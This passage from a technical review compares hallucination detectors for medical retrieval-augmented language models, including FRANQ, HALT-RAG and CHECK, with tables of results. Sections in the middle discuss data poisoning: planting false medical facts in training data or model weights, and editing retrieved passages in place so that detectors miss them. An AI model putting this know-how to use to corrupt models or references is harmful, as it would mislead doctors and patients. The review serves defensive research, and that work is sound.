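This would condemn the claim mainly for being 12 tokens long. FRANQ therefore calibrates each measure by isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases and maps each raw score to the share of training claims with similar scores that were true. In the main version, it fits the faithful measure only on faithful claims and the unfaithful measure only on unfaithful ones. If 90% of faithful training claims with scores near 0.28 were true, and 70% of unfaithful ones with scores near 0.07, the result becomes

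0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.72

FRANQ gives the claim a 28% chance of error, because the model tends to be right when it is this confident without the reference text. A rule that treated every unsupported claim as false would have given 90%.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on long answers to 76 questions, split into claims, and on short answers from four question sets, with 200 training and 1,000 test questions from each. They report two measures. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, and for a random score it equals the share of false claims. PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much accuracy improves when the system withholds its riskiest claims, up to half of all claims. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. The table compares FRANQ's main version with the best rival in each column, which was again picked after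 the test.

| Answers and model | Best rival, PR-AUC | FRANQ, PR-AUC | Best rival, PRR | FRANQ, PRR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long, Llama 3B | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.207 | 0.223 |
| Long, Falcon 3B | 0.162 | 0.173 | 0.258 | 0.354 |
| Long, Llama 8B | 0.102 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.184 |
| Long, Gemma 4B | 0.112 | 0.090 | 0.216 | 0.208 |
| Short, Llama 3B | 0.629 | 0.631 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
| Short, Falcon 3B | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.464 | 0.477 |
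| Short, Llama 8B | 0.640 | 0.647 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
| Short, Gemma 12B | 0.474 | 0.496 | 0.301 | 0.283 |

FRANQ has the best score in most cells, but usually by a small margin. Its more practical advantage is that it is always near the top, while the strongest competing method changes from column to column. All the methods are weak on long answers. About 6% of the claims that annotators could verify were false, so a PR-AUC of 0.14 is little more than twice what random scoring would get.

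The long-answer test also suits the method unusually well. Its prompt called for half of the claims to come from the passages and half from the models' own knowledge, so more than half of the claims were unfaithful, and most of those were true. In an ordinary medical system, the model is instructed to use only the passages, so an unfaithful claim is more likely to be a mistake.

Fadeeva and colleagues varied the parts one at a time. On long answers, the choice of measure for the faithful branch made little difference, but parametric knowledge was the best choice for the unfaithful branch almost regardless of the measure paired with it. Replacing AlignScore's number with a yes/no cut at 0.5 lowered the main version's PRR from 0.223 to 0.180 on Llama 3B's long answers and from 0.541 to 0.515 on its short ones. This is direct evidence that yes/no verdicts discard useful information. Many claims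 have only partial support. For example, AlignScore gave 0.61 to the claim that the best time to harvest chestnuts is a 10-to-30-day window, when the passage mentioned the window but didn't call it the best time.

They also trained XGBoost on the same three scores without specifying how to combine them. Its first decision tree had a similar structure, splitting first on AlignScore, then on claim probability for well-supported claims and on parametric knowledge for the others. But XGBoost's PRR was lower, at 0.149 on the long answers and 0.409 on the short ones. With so few labels, specifying the structure in advance evidently helped.

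FRANQ's formula is still vulnerable to a wrong reference. The outdated label entails the claim that sotorasib is approved only for lung cancer, so nearly all the weight goes to the faithful branch, where the label makes the model more confident. Fadeeva and colleagues simulated wrong references by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore alone then did no better than chance, with a PRR of −0.03. FRANQ reached 0.478, just above XGBoost's 0.471 on the same features, but for this test the researchers had switched the faithful branch to parametric knowledge. A developer would have to suspect the passages beforehand to make that change.

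### Trained combinations and the option to abstain

A meta-classifier can also decline to give a verdict, as in *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025). The system runs a source text and a model's output through two ready-made entailment models, which estimate whether one text supports or contradicts another. Goswami and Kurra train a small classifier on these estimates and on simple features such as length and shared words, then calibrate its output. The system's F1 score on the HaluEval benchmark was 0.98 for question answering, 0.78 for summaries and 0.74 for dialogue.

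When the system abstained on the roughly 10% of cases where it was least confident, precision rose from 71% to 80% on summaries and from 71% to 78% on dialogue. F1 barely changed on summaries and fell slightly on dialogue. Someone still has to judge the withheld cases, so abstaining selects claims for review rather than settling them. The reported calibration errors, all below 0.02, are probably too low, since Goswami and Kurra appear to have fitted the calibration on the same predictions they used to measure it.

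All of HALT-RAG's inputs compare the output with the source text, so it is a combination of checkers. If the source is wrong, that skews every input in the same direction. A token-probability score could be another feature in the same meta-classifier, but Goswami and Kurra didn't try one.

The best evidence on learned weights comes from *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026). It has the opposite limitation, because it combines only signals that need no reference: token probabilities, agreement among ten sampled answers, and the model's own assessment of its answer. Two of the three researchers had previously tuned a weighted average on short answers. The new study compares that average with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. It uses outputs from four Gemini and GPT models on nine datasets covering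 mathematics, factual questions, reading, code and long answers.

The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. The gain was often only 0.01 or 0.02, and reached about 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics. Chauhan and colleagues point out that they chose the best single score using the test data, which favours the baseline. But they also took the best of four combination methods in each setting, which favours the combinations. CoCoA, the fixed formula that did well in the BNY study, never came first.

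The gains depended on having different kinds of input. The combination beat its best component in 19 of 20 short-answer settings when it used only signals from text, such as agreement among samples, but in 11 when it used only the six closely related token-probability measures. This fits the earlier point about covariance and gives a reason to expect more from adding a checker than another uncertainty score, though Chauhan and colleagues didn't test that.

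### How many labels, and how long they last

In Chauhan and colleagues' experiments, the weighted average stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, logistic regression usually after 200 to 300, and the tree-based methods after 300 to 500. Fadeeva and colleagues found that FRANQ levelled off at about 120 short answers or 300 claims from long ones. A hospital department could label this many examples.

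But the number of false examples matters more than the total. For Llama 8B and Gemma 4B, FRANQ's 300 training claims from long answers included only about 15 false ones, and its main version split these between two branches. The results suggest that this was too few. A version that calibrated both measures on all the claims had a PRR of 0.40 with Gemma and −0.05 with Llama 8B. At the 0.3% error rate that CHECK's checker measured for answers from curated summaries, 300 random labels would include about one false answer on average, and finding 50 false answers would take nearly 17,000 labels.

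A low error rate can also make calibration look better than it is. FRANQ's main version had a calibration error of only 0.03 on Llama 3B's long answers, but about 94% of the claims in those answers were true. A program that gave every claim a 94% chance of being true would also be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it couldn't separate true claims from false ones.

The data can shift once a rule is in use, and the remedy depends on what changed. If only the share of false claims changes, the likelihood ratios stay the same and a developer can correct the starting odds. When one claim in ten was false, the claim about G12D had a 30% chance of being false. If one in a hundred is false, the same two scores give it a 4% chance. A logistic regression needs the same correction to its constant term. Without this correction, the rule would keep producing the old probabilities and send far too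 many claims to review.

Changing the starting odds doesn't help if the detectors behave differently on the new data. A flag from CHECK's classifier had a likelihood ratio of about 17 on the trial answers but less than 5 on the passages about disorders. Chauhan and colleagues tested milder shifts by training on one dataset and evaluating on another from the same field. The transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, and its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the new dataset. They didn't test a change of field or of language model.

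UniFact's results suggest that changing the language model could do much more damage. One of its classifiers, PTrue, estimates how likely the model considers its own answer to be true. On PopQA it had an AUROC of 0.62 with Qwen but 0.29 with Llama, so with Llama it usually ranked correct answers as riskier than false ones. A weight learned from Qwen's answers would have made the combined score for Llama worse. Developers who replace the language model therefore need a fresh set of labelled answers, at least to check that each score still ranks false answers as riskier than correct ones.

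## When one detector accepts a claim and the other flags it

A trained rule can estimate how likely a disputed claim is to be false, but it doesn't explain why the detectors disagree. The cause matters because the remedies differ. An outdated reference needs an update, while a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in other answers until someone retrains it. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues suspect contamination when the reference contradicts a claim that the classifier accepts, and faulty logic when the reference supports a claim that the classifier flags. Both explanations are plausible for some claims, but each has several more ordinary alternatives.

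### How often each disagreement occurs

The main text of the CHECK paper does not report how many times the detectors disagreed in either direction, or which one was right. It tests arbitration only on coverage gaps. The 42 disagreements on the trial answers come from a supplementary table that uses the checker's verdicts as the truth, so the checker counts as right in all of them by definition.

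The supplement also reports two tests with labels from other sources. The passages about disorders are labeled by whether GPT-4o was told to make them accurate or false, and the MedQA answers are labeled using the official answer key. A perfect checker would have disagreed with the classifier on these texts as follows.

| Test | Source of the labels | False texts that the classifier accepted | True texts that the classifier flagged |
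|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trial answers | CHECK's checker | 28 of 82 (34%) | 14 of 372 (4%) |
| Disorder passages | Instructions to GPT-4o | 2 of 63 (3%) | 16 of 77 (21%) |
| MedQA options | Exam key | about 230 of 3,819 (6%) | about 270 of 1,273 (21%) |

The share of disagreements in each direction depends on the kind of text. Two-thirds of the disagreements about trial answers are in the first direction, but nearly all of those about disorder passages are in the second.

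In the invented population of 10,000 claims, 30% of the claims that only the checker flags are false, compared with 12% of those that only the classifier flags. Both percentages depend on the overall rate of false claims. The checker is the only detector to flag 17% of the false claims and 4.5% of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.8. For the classifier, the figures are 12% and 9.5%, a ratio of 1.3. If the detectors' errors overlap, the ratios are 4.4 for the checker and 0.8 for the classifier. The table shows the percentage of disputed claims that are false at several overall rates of false claims.

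| False claims overall | Only the checker flags, independent errors | Only the checker flags, overlapping errors | Only the classifier flags, independent errors | Only the classifier flags, overlapping errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 33% | 12% | 8% |
| 30% | 62% | 65% | 35% | 26% |

If 0.3% of claims are false, the rate that CHECK's checker measured for answers from curated summaries, almost every disputed claim is true. If 30% are false, close to the rate for answers from titles alone, most claims that only the checker flags are false. When the detectors' errors overlap, a claim that only the classifier flags is slightly less likely to be false than a claim picked at random, because support from the reference lowers the probability more than the flag raises it. It is still more likely to be false than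 a claim that both detectors accept. For example, if 10% of all claims are false, 8% of those that only the classifier flags are false, compared with 1% of those that both detectors accept.

### The reference contradicts a claim that the classifier accepts

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues expect the classifier to miss contaminated claims and the database to reveal them. They therefore call CHECK "the first method to protect against data poisoning", the deliberate planting of falsehoods in training text. But they report no experiment on a poisoned model in the paper or its supplement. The supplement includes false paragraphs that GPT-4o wrote about disorders, to illustrate how easily someone could contaminate training data, but the researchers didn't train a model on them.

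Any protection also comes from the checker alone, since it would flag a poisoned claim with or without the classifier. Under CHECK's rule, the classifier's acceptance only changes an automatic rejection to a human review. The disagreement does suggest a possible cause, which could help a developer look for bad training data.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce harmful models. The 0.001% figure that Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues cite comes from this study, and NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, describes the resulting rise in the risk of medical harm as significant. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a news article about the study,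 recommends verifying outputs against biomedical knowledge graphs (databases of medical concepts and the relations between them), which is a reference-grounded check. The study appeared months before CHECK, so if this defence is the study's own, CHECK was not the first such defence.

### Would a poisoned claim look confident?

A poisoned claim produces this kind of disagreement only if the classifier accepts it, which requires most of the scoring models to have learned the same falsehood and to assign it a high probability.

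The first condition fails if an attacker alters a single model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers injected incorrect biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, without affecting its performance on other biomedical tasks. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts. If someone did this to the model that answers a doctor's questions, CHECK's other scoring models would still favour the truth. The classifier would probably detect the divergence and flag the claim, and the system would reject it as an ordinary hallucination. All five models are more likely to have learned a falsehood if many websites repeat it.

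The evidence on the second condition is mixed. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training existing language models on plausible misinformation. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, over 55% of responses flipped from correct to false, while ambiguity hardly changed. The small change in ambiguity suggests the models were about as decisive as before, which fits CHECK's assumption.

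Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that models trained on a false fact may not answer consistently with it. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each altered fact, and trained matching models on true statements. In direct tests, the poisoned models ranked the false capital above the true one 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four listed cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The program picked the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, compared with 0.3% to 7% for the truthfully trained models.

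With lighter poisoning of 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases. In the other 18, the false capital led by an average of only 0.30 natural-log units per token. If each name is one token and no other city is in contention, that lead corresponds to probabilities of 57% and 43% and an entropy of 0.98 bits. A classifier that uses entropy would probably flag such an answer, so a lightly poisoned fact could look like confusion. This model has only half a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

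The checker can also accept a poisoned claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit deliberately. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Some of the 15 omitted the inflated number. A lenient judge could accept such a vague claim by treating the 24 charges as support for it.

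### Confident errors without poisoning

Models also make confident errors that nobody planted. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when a model's main answer is wrong and 15 more samples all have the same meaning. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples, using four models and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

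| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy is partly true by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which all samples agreed. The drop in the other rows does not follow by definition from that selection, and it suggests that confident errors resemble facts in a model's probabilities and, to a lesser degree, in its hidden states.

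Larger models made fewer errors that varied across repeated samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, a classifier based on repeated samples will miss a growing share of the remaining errors, and reviewers will see more of them as contradictions that only the checker found.

Tan and colleagues don't know the cause. They suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, and contamination would explain only the misconceptions. One of their results is evidence against widely shared falsehoods as the usual cause. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. The exam study, in which two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it counted only questions that both models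 got wrong.

A false claim in a long answer can also look confident because of the claims before it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Qwen3 models write long answers and used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti measured each claim's semantic entropy by checking whether 25 other answers to the same prompt entailed it, contradicted it or did neither. Average entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in an answer. Unsupported claims that directly followed another were also nearly four times as common as first ones.

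The test covers only models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, although the paper is about the failings of bigger models, and no person checked Claude's labels. The comparison also leaves out true claims, so it doesn't show how often the detector would confuse these later fabrications with facts. Still, it suggests a problem for CHECK, whose scoring models process each token in the context of all the earlier ones. Once an answer contains "sotorasib targets KRAS G12D", those models give a higher probability to the further false claim that the drug shrinks tumours with G12D. Comparing models may help for slightly longer, because after the first fabrication the model's divergence from a larger model took about three tokens to fall halfway back to normal, while its own entropy did so within one.

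### Finding the cause of a contradiction

Contamination and ordinary confident errors can explain why only the checker flags a claim if the claim is false. But in the invented population, 405 of the 575 claims that only the checker flags are true, and it flags them because of a fault in the reference, the search or the judge.

A reference can be outdated, like the 2021 sotorasib label, and an official answer key can contain mistakes. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues cite a clinicians' review that found potential labelling errors in about 3% of MedQA questions, or about 38 of the 1,273 in the test. If the classifier accepted the right option in 79% of those questions, its overall rate, about 30 of its 230 apparent misses would be errors in the key.

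It is just as easy to match a claim to the wrong evidence. The astrocytoma summary gives a survival rate of 81.8% at one year and 63.6% at two. If the search returns only the two-year figure, a judge may mark a correct claim about one-year survival as contradicted. Judges can also misread the source text often. In the RAGTruth test described earlier, GPT-6 Sol flagged 29% of the responses that the source text supported.

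Contamination can therefore explain only a minority of these alerts. Suppose, generously, that it causes half of all false claims, and that the classifier misses 35% of the contaminated ones and 5% of the rest. Then about 149 of the 575 claims (26%) would be contaminated, and the label "potential contamination" would be wrong about three times in four. CHECK's own tests also contain counterexamples. Exam writers made up the roughly 230 wrong options that the classifier accepted, so a model could rate them as plausible without having learned them from bad data. The 28 trial answers mostly came from a model that had only a trial's title. It probably made normal-sounding guesses, which is a simpler explanation than false training text about that many individual trials.

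A reviewer can separate the explanations by asking first whether the claim is false and only then why.

| Question | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage concern the same drug, patients and time as the claim? | No | The search matched the wrong passage |
| Does a person, or a model from another family, find the same contradiction in it? | No | The judge misread the passage |
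| Does the current original source agree with the passage? | No | The reference is outdated or wrong |
| Do unrelated models give the same false answer when someone asks them an open question? | No | An ordinary confident error |
| Do unrelated models give the same false answer when someone asks them an open question? | Yes | Possible contamination |

A doctor needs only the first three questions. The fourth matters to the developer, but a "yes" is weak evidence that the false claim came from training text, because several models can make the same wrong inference without having been trained on it. Finding the claim in the training text would be much better evidence, if the developer can search it. If the disputed claim follows another false claim in the same answer, it also helps to score the disputed claim alone, since the earlier one may have made it look confident.

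While the claim awaits review, the system shouldn't present it as fact. It can withhold the claim, or show it beside the conflicting passage with the passage's source and date, so that a doctor can see that the label is from 2021. With 405 true disputed claims for every 170 false ones, withholding is the better default if showing a false claim does more than 2.4 times as much harm as hiding a true one. That seems likely for a drug's target or dose. The system also shouldn't automatically rewrite the answer to match the reference, because most of the disputed claims are true.

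### The reference supports a claim that the classifier flags

According to CHECK, when the checker accepts a claim but the classifier flags it, the disagreement often indicates a possible logic error. This interpretation is most plausible for a long statement that combines several facts. In the astrocytoma summary, five of the nine patients with reported tumour responses had a complete or partial response. Suppose a model writes, "Eleven patients enrolled and five responded, so the response rate among assessed patients was 45%." The first two numbers match the summary, so a checker that doesn't verify the percentage might accept the whole sentence. The correct rate is five of nine, or 56%. The classifier might flag "45" if its scoring models assign more probability to "56".

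A judge that followed CHECK's definition would have rejected the sentence, because nobody can deduce 45% from the summary. A logic error usually causes this disagreement only if the judge also makes a mistake, or if it approves an answer because each fact has support, without checking how the answer connects them.

The classifier doesn't test reasoning specifically either, and a rare name or a clumsy phrase can raise its score as easily as a bad inference. CHECK reports no test with labelled logic errors, so the word "often" isn't based on a count. MedQA comes closest because its questions require clinical reasoning, but its labels record only whether an option is correct, not whether a flagged option involves faulty logic.

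### Rare facts, new facts and unusual wording

False alarms by the classifier are the strongest rival explanation. In the invented population, they account for 855 of the 975 claims that only the classifier flags. In the tests on disorder passages and MedQA, they account for all such disagreements, apart from any caused by wrong labels. Those two tests assume a perfect checker, so they show that a classifier can produce many of these disagreements without any logic error, but they can't measure how often a flag exposes a checker's mistake.

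Every scoring model may assign a low probability to a true fact that rarely appears in training text, such as the two-year survival rate of 63.6%.

Direct evidence on rare facts is limited because CHECK's tests don't sort true claims by how common they are. The closest evidence is the higher false-alarm rate on the disorder passages. The classifier also ranked individual claims less accurately on those passages, which Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues attribute partly to the highly specialised descriptions of the disorders. This is consistent with the idea that unfamiliar facts cause false alarms.

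The higher rate may also have come from a threshold that was too low for the disorder passages. The classifier flagged more of both the true and the false material in them, but it still ranked whole passages very well. A higher threshold would probably have removed many of the false alarms while still catching most of the falsified passages. To isolate the effect of rarity, a researcher could take true claims of similar length and style, sort them by how often each fact occurs in a training dataset, and compare the false-alarm rates at one threshold.

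New facts should cause the same problem more predictably. Once a hospital adds the 2025 approval of sotorasib and panitumumab to its reference, the checker will accept the claim that the combination is an approved treatment for colorectal cancer. Scoring models trained on older text may still assign the claim a low probability. Keeping the reference current can therefore lead to more cases where the checker accepts a claim and the classifier flags it, and the models behind CHECK's classifier will fall further behind the reference each year unless the developers replace them.

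Wording can have a similar effect. "Seven of the eleven patients were alive after two years" and "the 24-month survival rate was 63.6%" report the same result, but a scoring model may give them very different probabilities.

The classifier may also flag a statement that is true, and so not a hallucination, but doesn't answer the question. If a doctor asks for sotorasib's target and the model replies that patients take the drug once a day, the reference can support the reply. Scoring models that process the question first may still assign the reply a low probability as an answer.

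Partial poisoning could also cause this kind of disagreement, although CHECK associates poisoning with the opposite kind. In the 15 cases where Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model still ranked the true capital first, the capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 natural-log units per token to 0.15. For one-token names, a lead of 0.15 is a split of about 54% to 46%. The model would often answer correctly and the reference would support the answer, but a classifier based on that model's probabilities could flag it as uncertain.

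### When the classifier is right

The remaining 120 of the 975 claims are false, but the checker accepted them. The wrong letter in "KRAS G12D" could be such a case, if the judge overlooks it and the classifier flags it. A second detector is most useful here, and the two can disagree without a logic error or a fault in the reference.

The reference may also be false, in which case the checker accepts claims that repeat it faithfully. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested a system that looks for poisoned passages before a language model uses them. The system reliably detected planted text with obvious traces (F1 score of 96.8%) but almost never detected edits that changed a fact in place. *Trustworthy RAG* attributes these misses to the method, which looks for surface signs of tampering, and concludes that tuning wouldn't fix them.

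Suppose someone changes G12C to G12D in a retrieved passage and the model repeats the error. The checker would accept the claim because it matches the passage. Scoring models that learned the correct letter and aren't given the passage would assign "D" a low probability, so the classifier could flag it. If they are given the passage, they may no longer assign "D" a low probability, and both detectors would accept the false claim. If the model instead ignores the passage and correctly answers G12C, the checker will report a contradiction and the classifier will accept the answer.

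### Finding the cause of a flag on supported text

Scoring the claim with and without the supporting passage can help separate these explanations. FRANQ takes similar measurements for its faithful and unfaithful branches, but here the difference between the two scores is what matters. If the scoring models give "63.6" a probability of 0.02 without the trial summary and 0.95 with it, the classifier probably flagged the claim because the scoring models lacked the information. The claim could then be a rare or new fact, or a faithful copy of a false reference.

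Neither detector can tell those two apart, so a reviewer needs a second source that doesn't derive from the first. If the claim rests on one of CHECK's summaries, the reviewer can check the summary against the registry record to find an error that Llama made while rewriting the record. The reviewer would need the trial's publication or its original data to find an error in the registry record itself.

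If the probability stays low even with the passage, the wording, the question or the support itself needs a closer look.

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score the claim with the passage, then consult an independent source | The probability rises and the source agrees | A true fact that is rare or new |
| Score the claim with the passage, then consult an independent source | The probability rises and the source disagrees | A false reference, faithfully repeated |
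| Restate the claim in plain words and score it again | The flag disappears | Unusual wording |
| Score the claim without the question | The flag disappears | A true statement that doesn't answer the question |
| Have a person check each step against the passage | The passage supports the facts but not the conclusion | A logic error |
| Have a person check each step against the passage | The passage doesn't support the facts | The judge misread the passage |

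This suggested sequence is untested, and some results will be ambiguous. Restating "KRAS G12D" in plain words could easily remove the mistake along with the odd phrasing, so the new version has to keep every name and number. The tests that only rescore text can run automatically before anyone looks at the claim, leaving the reviewer to compare sources and check the reasoning.

During the wait, the system can usually keep the claim visible, link it to the supporting passage and mark it as unconfirmed. There are 855 true claims for every 120 false ones, so withholding makes sense only if showing a false claim does more than 7.1 times as much harm as hiding a true one. If the detectors' errors overlap, that threshold rises to 11. The relative harm of showing a wrong dose could still exceed either threshold, so a system that gives doses should withhold them until a person has checked the number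 against the original source. For the survival rate in the astrocytoma trial, a link is probably enough, because a doctor can check the 63.6% figure against the summary in a few seconds.

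## When the reference is silent or contradicts itself

When the two detectors disagree, a reviewer has evidence on both sides, but in a coverage gap the checker has found nothing for or against the claim, so the verdict depends on the classifier alone. For example, if the search finds only a passage about sotorasib's dosage, the false claim about KRAS G12D and the true one about G12C both produce coverage gaps.

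Accepting a claim without the checker's support is much riskier. In the invented population with independent errors, 0.4% of the claims that both detectors accept are false, compared with 2.4% of all the claims that the classifier accepts. The rate may be higher than 2.4% for claims that the reference doesn't cover, because CHECK's training set contained none. Claims that a reference doesn't settle may be vaguer or concern rarer details, and either could change their token probabilities.

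### CHECK's rule and its workload

CHECK makes the classifier the judge of a coverage gap but still flags the text for a person to confirm. At the rates that Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report, 1,500 answers from each context would include about this many of each verdict:

| Context given to the model | Coverage gaps | Hallucinations | Judgment errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Title only | 435 | 465 | 30 |
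| Raw record | 240 | 54 | 36 |
| Curated summary | 30 | 4–5 | 10–11 |

A person confirms every gap whatever its score, so the classifier can move the riskiest answers to the front of the queue but can't shorten it. Giving the model a better document cuts the number of gaps from 435 to 30, partly because that document, the curated summary, is also the checker's reference. To shorten the queue with the classifier, a developer would have to accept the lowest-scoring gaps unread, which would require evidence that those answers are almost always true.

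### The twenty reviewed answers

CHECK's only test of this rule is small. Reviewers read the 10 gap answers with the highest hallucination scores and the 10 with the lowest, and agreed with the classifier on 19 of the 20. The 95% confidence interval for that agreement is about 75% to 99.9%.

The interval applies only to answers with extreme scores. If the 20 came from all 705 gaps in the table, 685 were not reviewed. A classifier that did equally well on the extremes but guessed on the rest would be right about 51% of the time overall, and this review would not have shown that.

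Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues don't report whether the one mistake was among the riskiest answers or the safest. A developer who wants to accept low-scoring gaps without reading them needs to know the error rate among the safest. If all ten of the safest answers were true, the 95% interval for the share of false answers would still extend to 31%. If one was false, it would extend to 45%.

The classifier may also have benefited from differences between contexts, as it may have in training. The hallucinations among the riskiest answers came mostly from prompts with little context, such as a title alone. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that gaps from titles, unlike those from raw records, are usually hallucinations. If the ten safest answers came mostly from records or summaries, a rule based only on the type of context could have done about as well. A random sample of 200 title-only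 gaps would be a fairer test, and would let reviewers measure an accuracy near 80% to within about six percentage points.

### Gaps that the judge creates

Many of the low-risk gaps were facts in the database that the judge had failed to match, so the reviewer needed to reread the reference rather than find another one.

Other judges make this mistake often. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gave language models five retrieved sentences for each scientific claim. Llama 3.1 answered "not enough evidence" for 24% of the claims labelled as supported and 40% of those labelled as contradicted. The published counts imply that about 22% of its "not enough evidence" verdicts were wrong. Some of these errors may have come from the search, because the five sentences didn't necessarily include the evidence.

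Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated the two sources of error by tracking whether the evidence reached the judge. They first made searching easy by using small collections built from evidence that human annotators had selected. The system still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 and reached a definite verdict on the other 18, but automatic validation rules overturned those 18 verdicts.

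One of their examples is a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The judge's written reasoning was correct that the passage refuted the claim, but its verdict field contained "supported". Because that verdict had no supporting passage behind it, the validation rules changed it to "not enough information". A reviewer who saw only the final verdict would have looked for missing evidence.

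### What to do with a gap

A system can search further, but this doesn't seem to help much. In the test with small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues found that repeated searches used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy. With the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages, a single search was 17 to 29 points less accurate, and none of the more elaborate search methods recovered the loss. These tests all used one model with nine billion parameters, and a stronger model might search better.

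It makes sense to have another model reread the passages before searching again, but the choice of model matters. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* also gave the five sentences to a model trained for entailment. In most disagreements, the language model found too little evidence to decide, while the entailment model judged the claim supported or refuted. Across all disagreements, the language model was right 76% to 78% of the time and the entailment model only 12% to 14%.

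Developers can also widen the reference. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, and another model checked their claims. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects, while a curated set of 133 websites had usable evidence on 779. But for the subjects with evidence, 42.8% of the claims were unverifiable on the websites, compared with 30.5% on Wikipedia. The website search excluded Wikipedia and used at most three pages per subject, so the study doesn't show how many claims would be unverifiable with both references. A human annotator agreed with 88% to 94% of the sampled "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts, which suggests that the evidence was insufficient for most of the claims marked unverifiable.

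The raw trial record is the obvious wider reference for CHECK, but Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues found that the judge failed to complete many more evaluations when it used these long files. A system could avoid many of these failures by consulting the raw record only when the usual reference is silent, and then only the section relevant to the question.

If the gap remains, the system has to show the claim with a caveat or withhold it until a person checks it. The better default depends on how many such claims are false. Suppose gaps contain true and false answers in the same proportions as the answers CHECK's checker settled. Withholding title-only answers is then better if showing a false answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as withholding a true one. The threshold is about 22 times for answers from raw records and over 300 times for answers from summaries. The system should therefore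 usually withhold title-only answers, but it can often show answers from a trial record with a note that the reference doesn't confirm them. Doses are an exception because a wrong one could do enough harm to exceed even the higher thresholds.

### Unsupported or contradicted

A hallucination rate depends on whether it includes claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. For GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the rate is 1.2% if only contradicted claims count and about 32% if all unsupported claims do. CHECK counts only contradictions. If it also counted claims the reference doesn't address, its rate would fall from 60% with titles to 2.3% with curated summaries, a 26-fold reduction instead of the hundredfold reduction the paper reports.

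Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compare two standards using 900 answers to general questions. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer is a hallucination if the reference *R* fails to support at least one of its claims *c*:

*R* ⊭ *c*

Under the factual standard, at least one claim must conflict with the reference or be a specific claim, such as a name or date, that is false:

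*R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is specific and false

Human annotators applied the factual standard, consulting outside sources where necessary, and labeled 401 answers as hallucinations and 499 as correct. Language models then judged the same answers using a separate prompt for each standard.

| Judge | Correct answers flagged, faithfulness prompt | Correct answers flagged, factual prompt | Hallucinations missed, faithfulness prompt | Hallucinations missed, factual prompt |
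|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

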